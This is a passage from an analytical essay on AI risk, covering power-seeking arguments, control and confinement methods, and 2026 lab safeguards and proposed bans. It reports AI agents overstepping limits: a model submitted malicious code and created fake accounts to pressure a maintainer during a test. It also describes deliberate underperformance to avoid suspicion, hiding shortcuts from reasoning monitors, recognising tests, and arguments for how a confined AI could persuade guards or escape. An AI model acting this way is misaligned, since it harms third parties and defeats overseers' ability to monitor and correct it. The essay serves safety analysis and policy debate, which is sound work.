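Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to make the case more rigorous. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, relies on counting. In a simplified version, a system can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of nine others. If we know nothing about its preferences and treat every ranking of the ten outcomes as equally likely, there is only a one-in-ten chance that shutting down is its best choice.

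Thorstad responds by replacing the single shutdown outcome with a place he calls Dreamland, which a system can never leave. It contains ninety harmless outcomes, each a slightly different way of counting sheep. By the same count, about 91% of systems (90 out of 99) would go to Dreamland. If that is right, people have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong because an intelligent system would regard the ninety outcomes as much the same, then counting outcomes is not a good guide to what a system would do. This seems a serious problem for the theorem, but it doesn't affect Omohundro's chess robot argument, because the robot's reason to stay on comes from its particular goal and not from a count of possible goals.

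Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to preserve what is right in the idea. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes and proves that, on several versions of this definition, a system with randomly chosen goals is at least as likely to choose more power as less. But he also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets a system rule out any one of them, leaving the others equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. Neither option is simply more powerful, because the better choice depends on the system's goal. If its goal is only to avoid one outcome, it should take the first option. If its goal is only to bring about one outcome, it should take the second, which gives it a chance of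 one half instead of one third.

The difficulty goes away when one option offers nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost anything with near certainty. A system with almost any goal would do better to choose that option, unless it already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up too much in the attempt. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict little about AI systems that have many rivals, but a good deal about one with a real chance of taking over. He doesn't claim that developers will produce random goals, and he leaves open how hard alignment will be.

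The premise therefore holds in a weaker form than Bostrom gave it. Many aims would give a system a reason to gain power, and that reason is strongest for the system people should worry about most, but whether the system acts on it depends on its other aims.

### An attack during a test

The best-documented misconduct by AI agents so far happened in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the conditions were deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes on his weblog, counts 19 cases in 122 attempts in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its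 own model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in nine of 43 runs.

In the most serious case, after failing to solve the problem in other ways, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

Both organisations then replayed the episode in simulation. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI gave the model a summary of its actions so far and then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would do harm. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports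 that the attack rate did not fall even when AISI repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of a simulation. The Indian Express adds that the model never made the opposite mistake of wrongly arguing that a target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models.

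This weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, because Mythos 5 could also give the right moral answer when asked, and it attacked anyway. But the episode is poor evidence of power-seeking. In a review of other incidents, Anthropic blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". That description also fits the July attack, since the model was trying to finish the job it had been given, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was seeking influence for later use. Its conduct is closer to Russell's cancer story than to a bid for control. A superintelligence could do great damage in the same way without seeking power.

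Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training explains this or whether the models had noticed they were being tested. Better training would mean that ordinary correction is working, but if the models had noticed, good test results will become less and less reliable as a guide to behaviour outside tests. In separate research, Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised a direct question about graders as a test and chose the answer they thought would look good.

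### Whether such a system could succeed

A system smarter than its supervisors would not necessarily defeat them, since it would also need resources that people could refuse it. In July, the agents had access to the open internet and still achieved nothing, and AISI's security staff discovered them by noticing unusual data transfers.

Some models already take their supervisors' reactions into account. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's published report on a Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Researchers found this reason stated in the model's own words, but a model that planned better might not reveal its reasoning.

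In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim is true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This finding is the strongest present support for putting control first, since an intelligence explosion would remove the protection that limited capability provides. However, METR's judgement is about what weak systems cannot do, so it doesn't show whether better safeguards would control a stronger one.

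Learning from weaker systems is also difficult because, as Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest, an unsafe system might imitate a benevolent one until it became powerful, knowing that people would destroy it if it showed its aims too early. On this view, a rational system would attack only when it expected to win, so a long record of good behaviour offers little reassurance. But if proponents treat both attempted attacks and their absence as evidence of danger, no observation could count against their view. It is fairer to conclude that good behaviour is evidence of good aims, but that this evidence is weaker when a system is better at recognising tests. Experiments like the one on o3 can help because they change what the model believes instead of asking it about its motives.

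### Time to notice and repair

AISI detected the July incident on the 28th, three days after the agents' activity began. It then tightened its security and monitoring, and twelve weeks later, on 23 October, it published its study of why the model had misbehaved. That is a reasonable speed for careful work, but Anthropic finished training new internal models while researchers were still explaining the failure.

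Ord gives several reasons why recursive self-improvement could make this much worse. The most basic is that it would probably speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it. Suppose AI instantly does nine-tenths of the research that makes systems more capable, but only half of the research that makes them safe, and people do the rest at their old pace. Capability research then goes ten times as fast and safety research twice as fast. A safety problem that used to take a year now takes six months, during which capabilities advance as much as they used to in five years. Discussion in companies and parliaments might not speed up at all.

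AI improves fastest at work that can be checked automatically, and nobody has an automatic check for whether a system's aims are good. AI may therefore speed up safety research less than capabilities research, though if it sped up both equally, the gap between them would not widen.

Ord warns of larger jumps between releases. If a company releases a model every four months and progress becomes ten times as fast, each release would represent more than three years of progress at the earlier pace. People learned from the July incident because Mythos 5 was capable enough to attempt the attack but not to succeed.

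The more generations there are, the more likely it is that one misaligned system corrupts its successors. Suppose checks miss a badly misaligned system only 2% of the time. At a 10% gain per generation, a hundredfold gain would take 49 generations, and the chance that at least one such system gets through is about 63%. This crudely assumes that each generation carries the same independent risk. Later checks might also catch an inherited fault, but they would have to catch it in a system that the faulty one had helped to design, and they might rely on tools it had also designed.

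This argument depends on the intelligence explosion being fast, which is the part with the least evidence. Klainerman denies that present systems come close to a self-sustaining acceleration, and METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times its earlier pace, not ten times. At that pace, safety researchers are under pressure but could still keep up.

### If the explosion is slow

A separate argument for danger does not depend on speed or require an intelligence explosion. Thorstad sets out a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this version, by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, and there will be strong incentives to build them. Systems with the right aims will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong aims that still look attractive to use. Some of the systems with the wrong aims will seek power over people, and this will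 grow until humanity as a whole has lost control, which would be a catastrophe.

Slowness does weaken the case in two ways, however. People would have years to learn from early failures, and there would probably be many AI systems of similar strength. Tarsney's reasoning suggests that the pull towards power is harder to predict in such a world. Bostrom similarly conceded in 2012 that a system competing with equally strong rivals may find the resources already taken, and that nobody fully understood how rivals would change its reasons for acting.

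Slow progress helps less with faults that stay hidden. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek a grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other aim, for instance to avoid being modified. A model of the second kind has no reason to keep pleasing its graders once they can no longer affect it. It could work faultlessly for twenty years while companies gave it more and more to do, leaving no accidents to learn from. The extra time would help only if researchers used it to find ways to uncover such aims.

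On a slow path, the argument supports a more modest conclusion than the original. People can correct early systems much as they have corrected other technologies, so they don't need a finished method of control before the first powerful system exists, only before they build one whose work they can no longer judge or that they can no longer stop. They might reach that point without any visible break, and a company competing with its rivals would have good commercial reasons not to look for it.

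## Shaping the machine's aims and confining it

Chalmers distinguishes two ways to control an AI system before it can outwit people. Internal constraints shape its goals or abilities, while external constraints limit its contact with people and the world, for instance by keeping it off the internet.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sorts the methods slightly differently, into "motivation selection", which shapes what a system wants, and "capability control", which limits what it can do. Capability control includes confining the system, giving it incentives to cooperate, deliberately keeping it weak, and installing tripwires that shut it down if it does something suspicious. The two schemes mostly match, except that keeping a system weak counts as an internal constraint for Chalmers and as capability control for Bostrom. Bostrom considers capability control temporary at best, because anyone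 who wants to benefit from a superintelligence eventually has to let it do something.

### Serving human beings

In 1959, Good proposed giving the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser reprints, he explained why an off switch could not replace that aim. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. A busy manager might approve each step as an ordinary staffing decision. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' motivation, as they should with politicians.

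The most direct way to give a machine an aim is to write it down. Some AI designs choose actions using a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and Chalmers notes that whoever writes the function in effect controls the system's values. This approach assumes that people can state what they want without omitting anything important. Suppose designers award one point for every injury prevented and forget to give freedom any value. Locking a thousand people indoors might prevent ten injuries a year, so it would earn ten points and lose none. Adding a term for freedom fixes that case, but there may be other omissions nobody has noticed.

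Science fiction writers saw this problem early. Muehlhauser's timeline includes Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which machines follow a directive close to Good's wording, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They interfere in every part of life and lobotomise people who resist.

A powerful system could endanger people without having any hostile aim. Chalmers points out that if it values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence, people cannot expect to survive in the long run. The economist Robin Hanson thinks it matters more that AI systems obey the law than that they share human values. Chalmers replies that a system much more powerful than people would have little incentive to obey their laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants. Hanson's proposal looks better for a world with many AI systems of similar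 strength, because they could have their own reasons to want laws that everyone follows.

Vinge worried instead that any built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous machine. This has not happened so far. The leading companies sell models that refuse some requests, and customers keep buying them. But those rules make the models only slightly less useful to buyers. Vinge's argument applies to rules that make a system noticeably worse at its work, as several of the methods below would.

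### Limited goals

Designers could also avoid giving a system broad aims. Chalmers imagines one that answers questions or carries out specified tasks but has no goals of its own. With a responsible owner, such a system would probably pose fewer risks than an independent agent.

He sees two weaknesses. The best route to high intelligence may be a general one that brings autonomy with it, and any intelligence explosion among such limited systems would itself be limited. Even if the limited systems work, somebody will eventually build systems without these limits. He still thinks there is a case for building limited systems first. Bostrom's version, which he calls "domesticity", gives the system a goal so modest that it has no reason to do much in the world. It is hard to state a goal that stays modest, as the example of the 32 paperclips shows.

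Recent experience suggests that some safeguards disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into the limits of their environment. A newer model, which could work towards an objective for much longer, often kept trying. The earlier models' tendency to give up was a weakness that also worked as a safeguard, and it went away when the company made the model better at long tasks.

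### Learning what people value

If people can't write down everything they care about, perhaps a system can learn it. Chalmers distinguishes two things it might learn to value, and each could go wrong differently.

- It could value what people value, such as peace or scientific progress. It might then compete with people for those things.
- It could value the fulfilment of human wishes, whatever they are. It might then change people's wishes to ones that are easier to fulfil.

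For example, a system of the latter sort could persuade everybody to want only cheap entertainment, and would then score very well.

Good suggested a bolder version in 1982. He wrote that philosophers had failed to settle the basic problems of ethics in 2,500 years, so one approach might be to build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it to solve them. Bostrom later developed the idea of leaving the choice of values to the machine's better judgement, which he called "indirect normativity". It has the same weakness as Good's hope that the machine would explain how to control it, because people would first have to make the machine honest.

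In practice, developers shape a system's aims by training it. Chalmers observed that they don't directly control the final state of a learning system. They choose where it starts, how it learns and which actions to reward, and the resulting system tends to produce the kinds of actions they rewarded. He was more worried about evolving AI systems by selection, because systems bred for their own reproduction are unlikely to defer to another species.

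A disposition to produce approved actions is weaker than an aim. The experiments on o3 showed this, since the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz's review of Google's safety report on that model, quotes a line of reasoning in which the model decides against a piece of sabotage because it would otherwise become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. The decision was right, but a model that behaves well for that reason might not do so when it doesn't expect anyone to write about it. One line proves little about the model as a whole, but people who saw only the decision could not tell the reason for it.

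### Starting from human minds

Chalmers favoured reaching greater-than-human intelligence by emulating or enhancing human brains. An emulation of a person would probably start with that person's basic values. Chalmers admits that human values are imperfect, but at least people understand the imperfections well. However, an emulation's ordinary wish to survive might lead it to care more about other emulations than about biological humans, and designers might alter its values after making it.

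Vinge had also hoped that building up from human beings would be clearly safer, but he concluded that it was not. Millions of years of evolution have led people to treat competition as deadly, and enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". A mind built from scratch might be much kinder. Chalmers is more convincing about predictability and Vinge about kindness, so the choice between the two approaches depends on whether people would prefer a familiar risk to one they understand less well.

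Developers have largely made this choice already. Machine learning produced capable systems long before anyone could emulate a human brain, and Chalmers had thought it unrealistic to deter all other research while waiting for emulation. Today's systems learn a lot about human values from human writing, but an emulated person would also hold those values.

### Aims that survive redesign

If one of these methods works, the first greater-than-human system will have good aims. It will then help to design its successor, which will design another, and the aims have to survive every step. Chalmers describes two ways they might be lost. A system might put something more urgent ahead of passing on good values, for instance if saving the world required a powerful successor at once and left no time to get its values right. Or the redesign could have unforeseen effects, even if every system tried to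 preserve its values.

If a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, each redesign must have a 99.8% chance of preserving good aims for those aims to have a 90% chance of surviving to the end. That allows about one failure in 465 redesigns. No developer could show that its methods are that reliable, because nobody has built anything like 465 generations of models and counted the failures.

That calculation assumes the same risk for every generation, but the risk might fall. A system that really values human welfare has a reason to build successors that value it too, and a more capable system should be better at doing so. If the chance of losing the aims began at 5% and halved with each generation, the aims would have about a 90% chance of surviving any number of generations. Nearly all of the danger would then lie in the first few generations, when people can still take part. So it matters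 a great deal whether skill at preserving aims improves as quickly as other skills. It may not, because designers have no automatic way to check a system's aims.

The most ambitious answer is provably friendly AI, which Yudkowsky and others have advocated. Its designers would prove mathematically that the first system will always have certain benign values, and that any system with those values will create only systems that share them. By induction, every successor would also be benign, which would eliminate the problem of accumulating errors.

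Such a proof needs an exact definition of "benign", which again raises the difficulty of writing down human values. It also needs a design simple enough to prove things about, and true assumptions about the world. Chalmers thought it optimistic to expect superintelligence to arrive this way, though he regarded provable friendliness as an ideal worth aiming for. Without a proof, he would make the first generation's values as good as possible and leave those systems to work out how to perpetuate them. Present AI systems fall far short of the ideal, because their behaviour depends on an enormous number of learned parameters that nobody wrote and nobody can translate into a statement about aims.

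### A cautious intelligence explosion

Designers could also slow the process down by making the first human-level and greater-than-human systems strongly dislike creating further systems. People would study these systems carefully and decide whether to go on. If they did, they would build the next generation with the same dislike, so that it didn't immediately produce another. Chalmers, who calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion", described the method as "very far from foolproof" but thought it might improve the odds.

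The system's makers would have to word the aversion carefully. A system that dislikes creating successors might still improve itself, as Good's selfish machine would. If its makers instead taught it to dislike the existence of new systems, it would have a reason to interfere with anyone who tried to build one, including its makers.

The method is also slow. If people studied each generation for a year, 49 generations would take almost half a century, and a rival without the aversion could finish much sooner. Chalmers expected financial and military competition to push developers towards ignoring such constraints. The leading companies now use their models to help build the next ones.

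### The leakproof singularity

Even designers who believe they have given a system good aims will want to check before releasing it. As an external constraint, Chalmers proposes creating AI inside a simulated world, where it can act freely without affecting anything outside.

He presented this hopefully in a 2009 talk. According to an audience member's account, dw2blog's *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he considered evolution inside a simulated world the most plausible and the safest route to superintelligence. The system's makers would allow no outside input, go slowly, and provide no "red pills", a reference to the pill in *The Matrix* that lets people leave a simulated world.

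By the time he published his paper in 2010, Chalmers had decided that a leakproof singularity was unattainable. His reasoning goes step by step.

1. A system that nobody observes is useless, and once people observe it, information has leaked out and affected them.
2. People control the exit. They can connect the system to the internet or give it a body, and much of the benefit they hope for lies in doing so.
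3. A system that can talk to people can therefore try to persuade them. It could point out how many lives it would save in the coming months if they let it out.
4. Silence would not be enough. A superintelligence that had read human texts could model human psychology and behave in ways that make observers want to release it.
5. Its makers would therefore have to keep information about people from getting in. But they designed the virtual world, and a superintelligence might infer a good deal about them from its quirks.

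He concluded that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will." For the persuasion step, he cites Yudkowsky's "AI-boxing" experiments of 2002, in which a person played the confined AI and tried to talk another person into releasing it. Yudkowsky reported success in his first two attempts but did not publish the conversations. These experiments show that people can talk a willing opponent out of a firm resolution. They are weak evidence about a team of guards with written rules, who could refer a difficult decision to someone the system has never spoken to.

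The argument is weaker for less capable systems, which is why Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds. He thought it reasonable to expect an initial period in which people could observe early systems without giving them any control over the real world. He also suggested computing the system's thinking separately from the physics of its virtual world. The system would then find no brain in its simulated body and might well conclude that its mind was not physical. It would also struggle to modify itself, which would slow any intelligence explosion.

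If the system proved undesirable, its makers could leave it in isolation. Chalmers thought that switching off the simulation might be unacceptable, because it would amount to genocide if the inhabitants were conscious, but that the makers could run it more slowly while they worked on something else. If the system proved helpful, they could remove the barriers in stages, beginning with limited communication and only later giving it a body and access to its own code.

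Vinge had already dismissed confinement as "intrinsically impractical" in 1993. He imagined a captive that thinks a million times faster than its masters and so has years to look for a way out. In an earlier wording that Muehlhauser quotes, the captive gives its masters "helpful advice" that happens to set it free. According to Vinge, the engineer Eric Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming but believed that people could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely.

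How well confinement works depends largely on what people want from the machine. A simple program can check a mathematical proof, so nobody needs to trust the machine that found it. But people have to judge advice on economic policy themselves, so Vinge's worry applies. A writer named Cade described this dilemma in 1966, in a passage included in Muehlhauser's timeline. If a government restricts the data it gives a superhuman machine, the machine makes worse political decisions, but without restrictions the government has practically surrendered the country to the machine's judgement.

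Vinge's argument from speed also assumes that a way out exists. If there is none, extra time to think won't help the machine escape. But real confinement consists mostly of complicated software, which usually has flaws.

### Whether a perfect guard is possible

Confinement would be much easier if a procedure could examine any program and determine in advance whether it would harm people. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no such procedure can exist. Their proof uses Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

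1. Suppose there is a perfect guard. For any program and any input, it always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program P. Write a new program that first runs P and then, if P ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if P stops.
4. By asking the guard about the new program, anyone could find out whether P stops. This works for every P, so the guard would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Therefore there is no perfect guard.

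For example, let P search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To judge the new program, the guard would have to settle whether such a number exists, a question that has been open since 1742. Alfonseca and colleagues applied the result to superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program, so its guard would have to be able to judge every program.

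The theorem is correct, but it only rules out a guard that is right about every program. People choose which program to build, and they may be able to design one they can check. A program that adds two numbers and stops is easy to judge. Programmers can also use restricted languages in which every loop has a fixed limit, so every program must stop. The theorem also allows a guard that blocks any program it can't judge. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no program can recognise every possible virus, yet people still run computers with reasonable safety.

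This reply also answers a possible objection to provably friendly AI, since proving something about one carefully designed system is different from deciding it for all systems. But requiring proof limits usefulness. A cautious guard would block many harmless programs, and a system that could build only successors it had proved safe would have to pass over many better designs. Vinge's point about competition applies here too. Nobody designed today's leading models to be checkable, and the main obstacle to checking them is that people don't understand how they work. Unlike the halting problem, which is permanent, that is a practical problem that researchers might solve.

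### What the laboratories do in 2026

During 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of isolated test and training environments, and in one case they broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the controls the company now uses. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, these controls combine alignment, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring, so that one layer can limit the damage when another fails. The emphasis among these layers changes as a model moves towards release, and the model has to pass a safety review before each move.

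| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, inside isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for ordinary work outside isolation | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | Alignment, filters and investigation afterwards |

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI makes isolation its main safeguard during research because it thinks alignment alone can't yet be relied on to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* describes how the models practise on a stored collection of web pages instead, so they can learn to use the web without affecting anybody's website.

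TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that physically separating the data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he questioned whether the extra security would be worth the cost. Anthropic has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

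OpenAI requires that the boundary hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. To test it, the company tells teams of its strongest models to try to get out, and it has repaired previously unknown flaws that they found. Chalmers never considered this method, which partly answers Vinge. If the confined AI gets better at finding flaws, so do the models that test the boundary, and they can start first. But the test covers only flaws that today's models can find, and OpenAI accepts that stronger models may discover others.

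OpenAI has also built a central way to halt its research. When someone gives the order, the system stops the models' output within 35 seconds, whatever program the researchers are running. 日本時事新聞 explains that the delay comes from briefly stored permissions, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate. For a model that works ten times as fast as a person, 35 seconds is equivalent to about six minutes of human work, and for Vinge's captive it would be 13 months.

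Noticing a problem usually takes longer than stopping it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), in August OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If a critical boundary had likely been breached, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. An AI working at ten times human speed could do ten hours of human work in that hour. The research system now stops a job automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet, which removes the human delay for the most obvious kind of failure.

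Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. Help Net Security also reports that OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That would let monitoring keep up with faster systems, but the monitor would need good aims too. A monitor from the same family as the model it watches may share that model's faults.

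OpenAI wants developers to write safety cases for training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines these as comprehensive, structured arguments about risk, based on evidence. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. A safety case shifts the burden of proof from critics to the developer, who must show that continuing is safe, as proponents of early control ask. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that OpenAI expects the process to slow its releases.

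Much of the evidence in a safety case would come from tests of the model's behaviour, which are less useful if the model can tell that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines would have developers track how often models recognise tests, block further progress if the rate passes a set threshold, and keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens after training.

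Chalmers closed his discussion of constraints with a footnote containing seven maxims. They can be set beside current practice.

| Chalmers's maxim | Leading developers in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Build human-based AI first, if possible | They reached capable systems through machine learning |
| If not, give AI human-friendly values | They try to, by training |
| Make the first systems averse to creating successors | They use AI to help build its successors |
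| Go slow | Progress has sped up, apart from some short pauses |
| Create AI in virtual worlds | OpenAI trains in isolation, then lets staff use the models outside it |
| No red pills | OpenAI pays for constant attempts to find a way out |
| Minimise input | They train on vast amounts of human writing |

The last row matters most for the argument that confinement fails. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence could manipulate its observers if it had read enough human texts, and every leading model has been trained on enough of them. Developers have worked hard to stop models from escaping but have hardly tried to limit what models learn about people, because they would have little use for a model that knew nothing about people.

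### Reading a model's reasoning

Current models write out much of their reasoning in words before they act, which gives supervisors a source of information that Chalmers did not foresee. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI tests how easy its models are to monitor, and considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat.

A natural next step would be to penalise the model whenever its reasoning contains a plan to cheat. Google accidentally did something like this in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), when it applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have made the training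 look much more effective than it was.

A model penalised for describing a shortcut in its reasoning can avoid the penalty by dropping either the shortcut or the description, and training rewards both equally. Google therefore does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and OpenAI's guidelines keep automatic graders from seeing it. Supervisors can read the reasoning but must be careful about training on it, because correcting every bad intention they find may teach the model to stop writing its intentions down.

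Monitoring a model's written reasoning is only a partial safeguard, even when no one has penalised that reasoning. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a motive to, though doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. Google found no sabotage of safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt the model. The loss of performance protects supervisors, since a model that needs to write out a difficult plan has to expose it. More capable models could probably plan more tasks without writing anything down, so this protection should shrink as models improve.

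### What weakens as systems improve

Physical constraints hold up best. A system, however intelligent, can't send data through a cable that isn't there or use computing power it doesn't have. But people remove these constraints themselves, because a system without access can't do most of what they built it for. When OpenAI moves a model into internal use, the model can reach the internet, the company's source code and its staff's messages. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk.

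Software barriers are harder to judge. More capable systems find more flaws, but defenders can use them too, and if they repair each flaw they may eventually run short of flaws to repair. But defenders have to find nearly all of them, because a system trying to get out needs only one. Barriers that rest on human judgement look the weakest, because a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at judging whether advice is sound, a test result is genuine or a request for more access is reasonable.

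Good aims are the one constraint that could grow stronger with capability. A system that wanted to serve people would get better at understanding what they need and at building successors that want the same. A system with bad aims would likewise get better at pursuing and hiding them. Internal constraints therefore matter more as systems improve, but people can check them properly only while external constraints still hold and while they can still judge what they see. The early observation Chalmers wanted has to happen before either condition fails. OpenAI's stages also start with isolation and rely more on alignment as a model gains access, but the company says it can't yet rely on alignment alone.

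## Limiting who builds it and how fast

Giving AI systems good aims and isolating them protects people only from systems whose developers take these precautions. A company that spends an extra year making its model safe achieves little if a rival releases a dangerous one in the meantime. Some proposals would therefore limit who may build the most capable systems, how much computing power developers may use, or how quickly one system may follow another.

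Good made an early proposal of this kind in his 1962 essay. He thought that sooner or later there should be only one such machine, "under the control of the United Nations", because several might come into conflict. He didn't explain how the United Nations would get the machine or keep anyone from building another. If the first two appeared in America and Russia, he expected them to meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government. His plan relies on the machines to do the hardest part, getting rival states to give up their own machines, and a government worried about control would be unlikely to accept a merger that its own machine had arranged.

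Vinge wrote that progress toward the singularity would continue even if every government understood the danger and feared it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such things "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The cadets and staff whom Chalmers questioned at West Point reasoned the same way, expecting a foreign power to take the lead if the United States held back.

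This argument holds only if somebody stays outside the ban, so it depends on whether states could check on one another. In 1993 such checks looked hopeless because, for all anyone knew, a clever program on an ordinary computer might be enough to create superintelligence. Today's most capable models need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which inspectors can count.

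### A ban until safety is shown

The best-known call for a ban on developing superintelligence is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), which would keep the ban in place at least until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 71,000 people have now signed. The organisers wanted to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and they left open who would enforce the ban and who would decide whether scientists agree.

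In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. The agency would enforce the ban, but only in the United States.

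The most detailed plan for a worldwide ban comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that an American pause would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would buy perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. Their draft treaty therefore has the United States and China lead a coalition that tries to bring in every other state. It limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a run takes:

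| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring, using only techniques on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The limit for further training of existing models is a tenth of the limit for new ones.

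To enforce these limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The threshold of 16 makes sense because a hidden cluster that small would take too long to complete a large run. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about two years of continuous use to reach 10²⁴ operations. They would pass 10²² in about a week, however, so a small group could still secretly carry out a smaller run that legally needs approval.

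Limits on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the treaty would then allow it. After ten years, the 16 unmonitored chips could train it in about 30 hours.

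The draft therefore also prohibits research that would make general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. Its drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and leave room for specialised work such as medical diagnosis. They think states could check compliance because so few people do this research. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. States would interview researchers, keep track of their jobs and offer asylum to whistleblowers. There is some precedent for this. From 1994, an international centre kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects.

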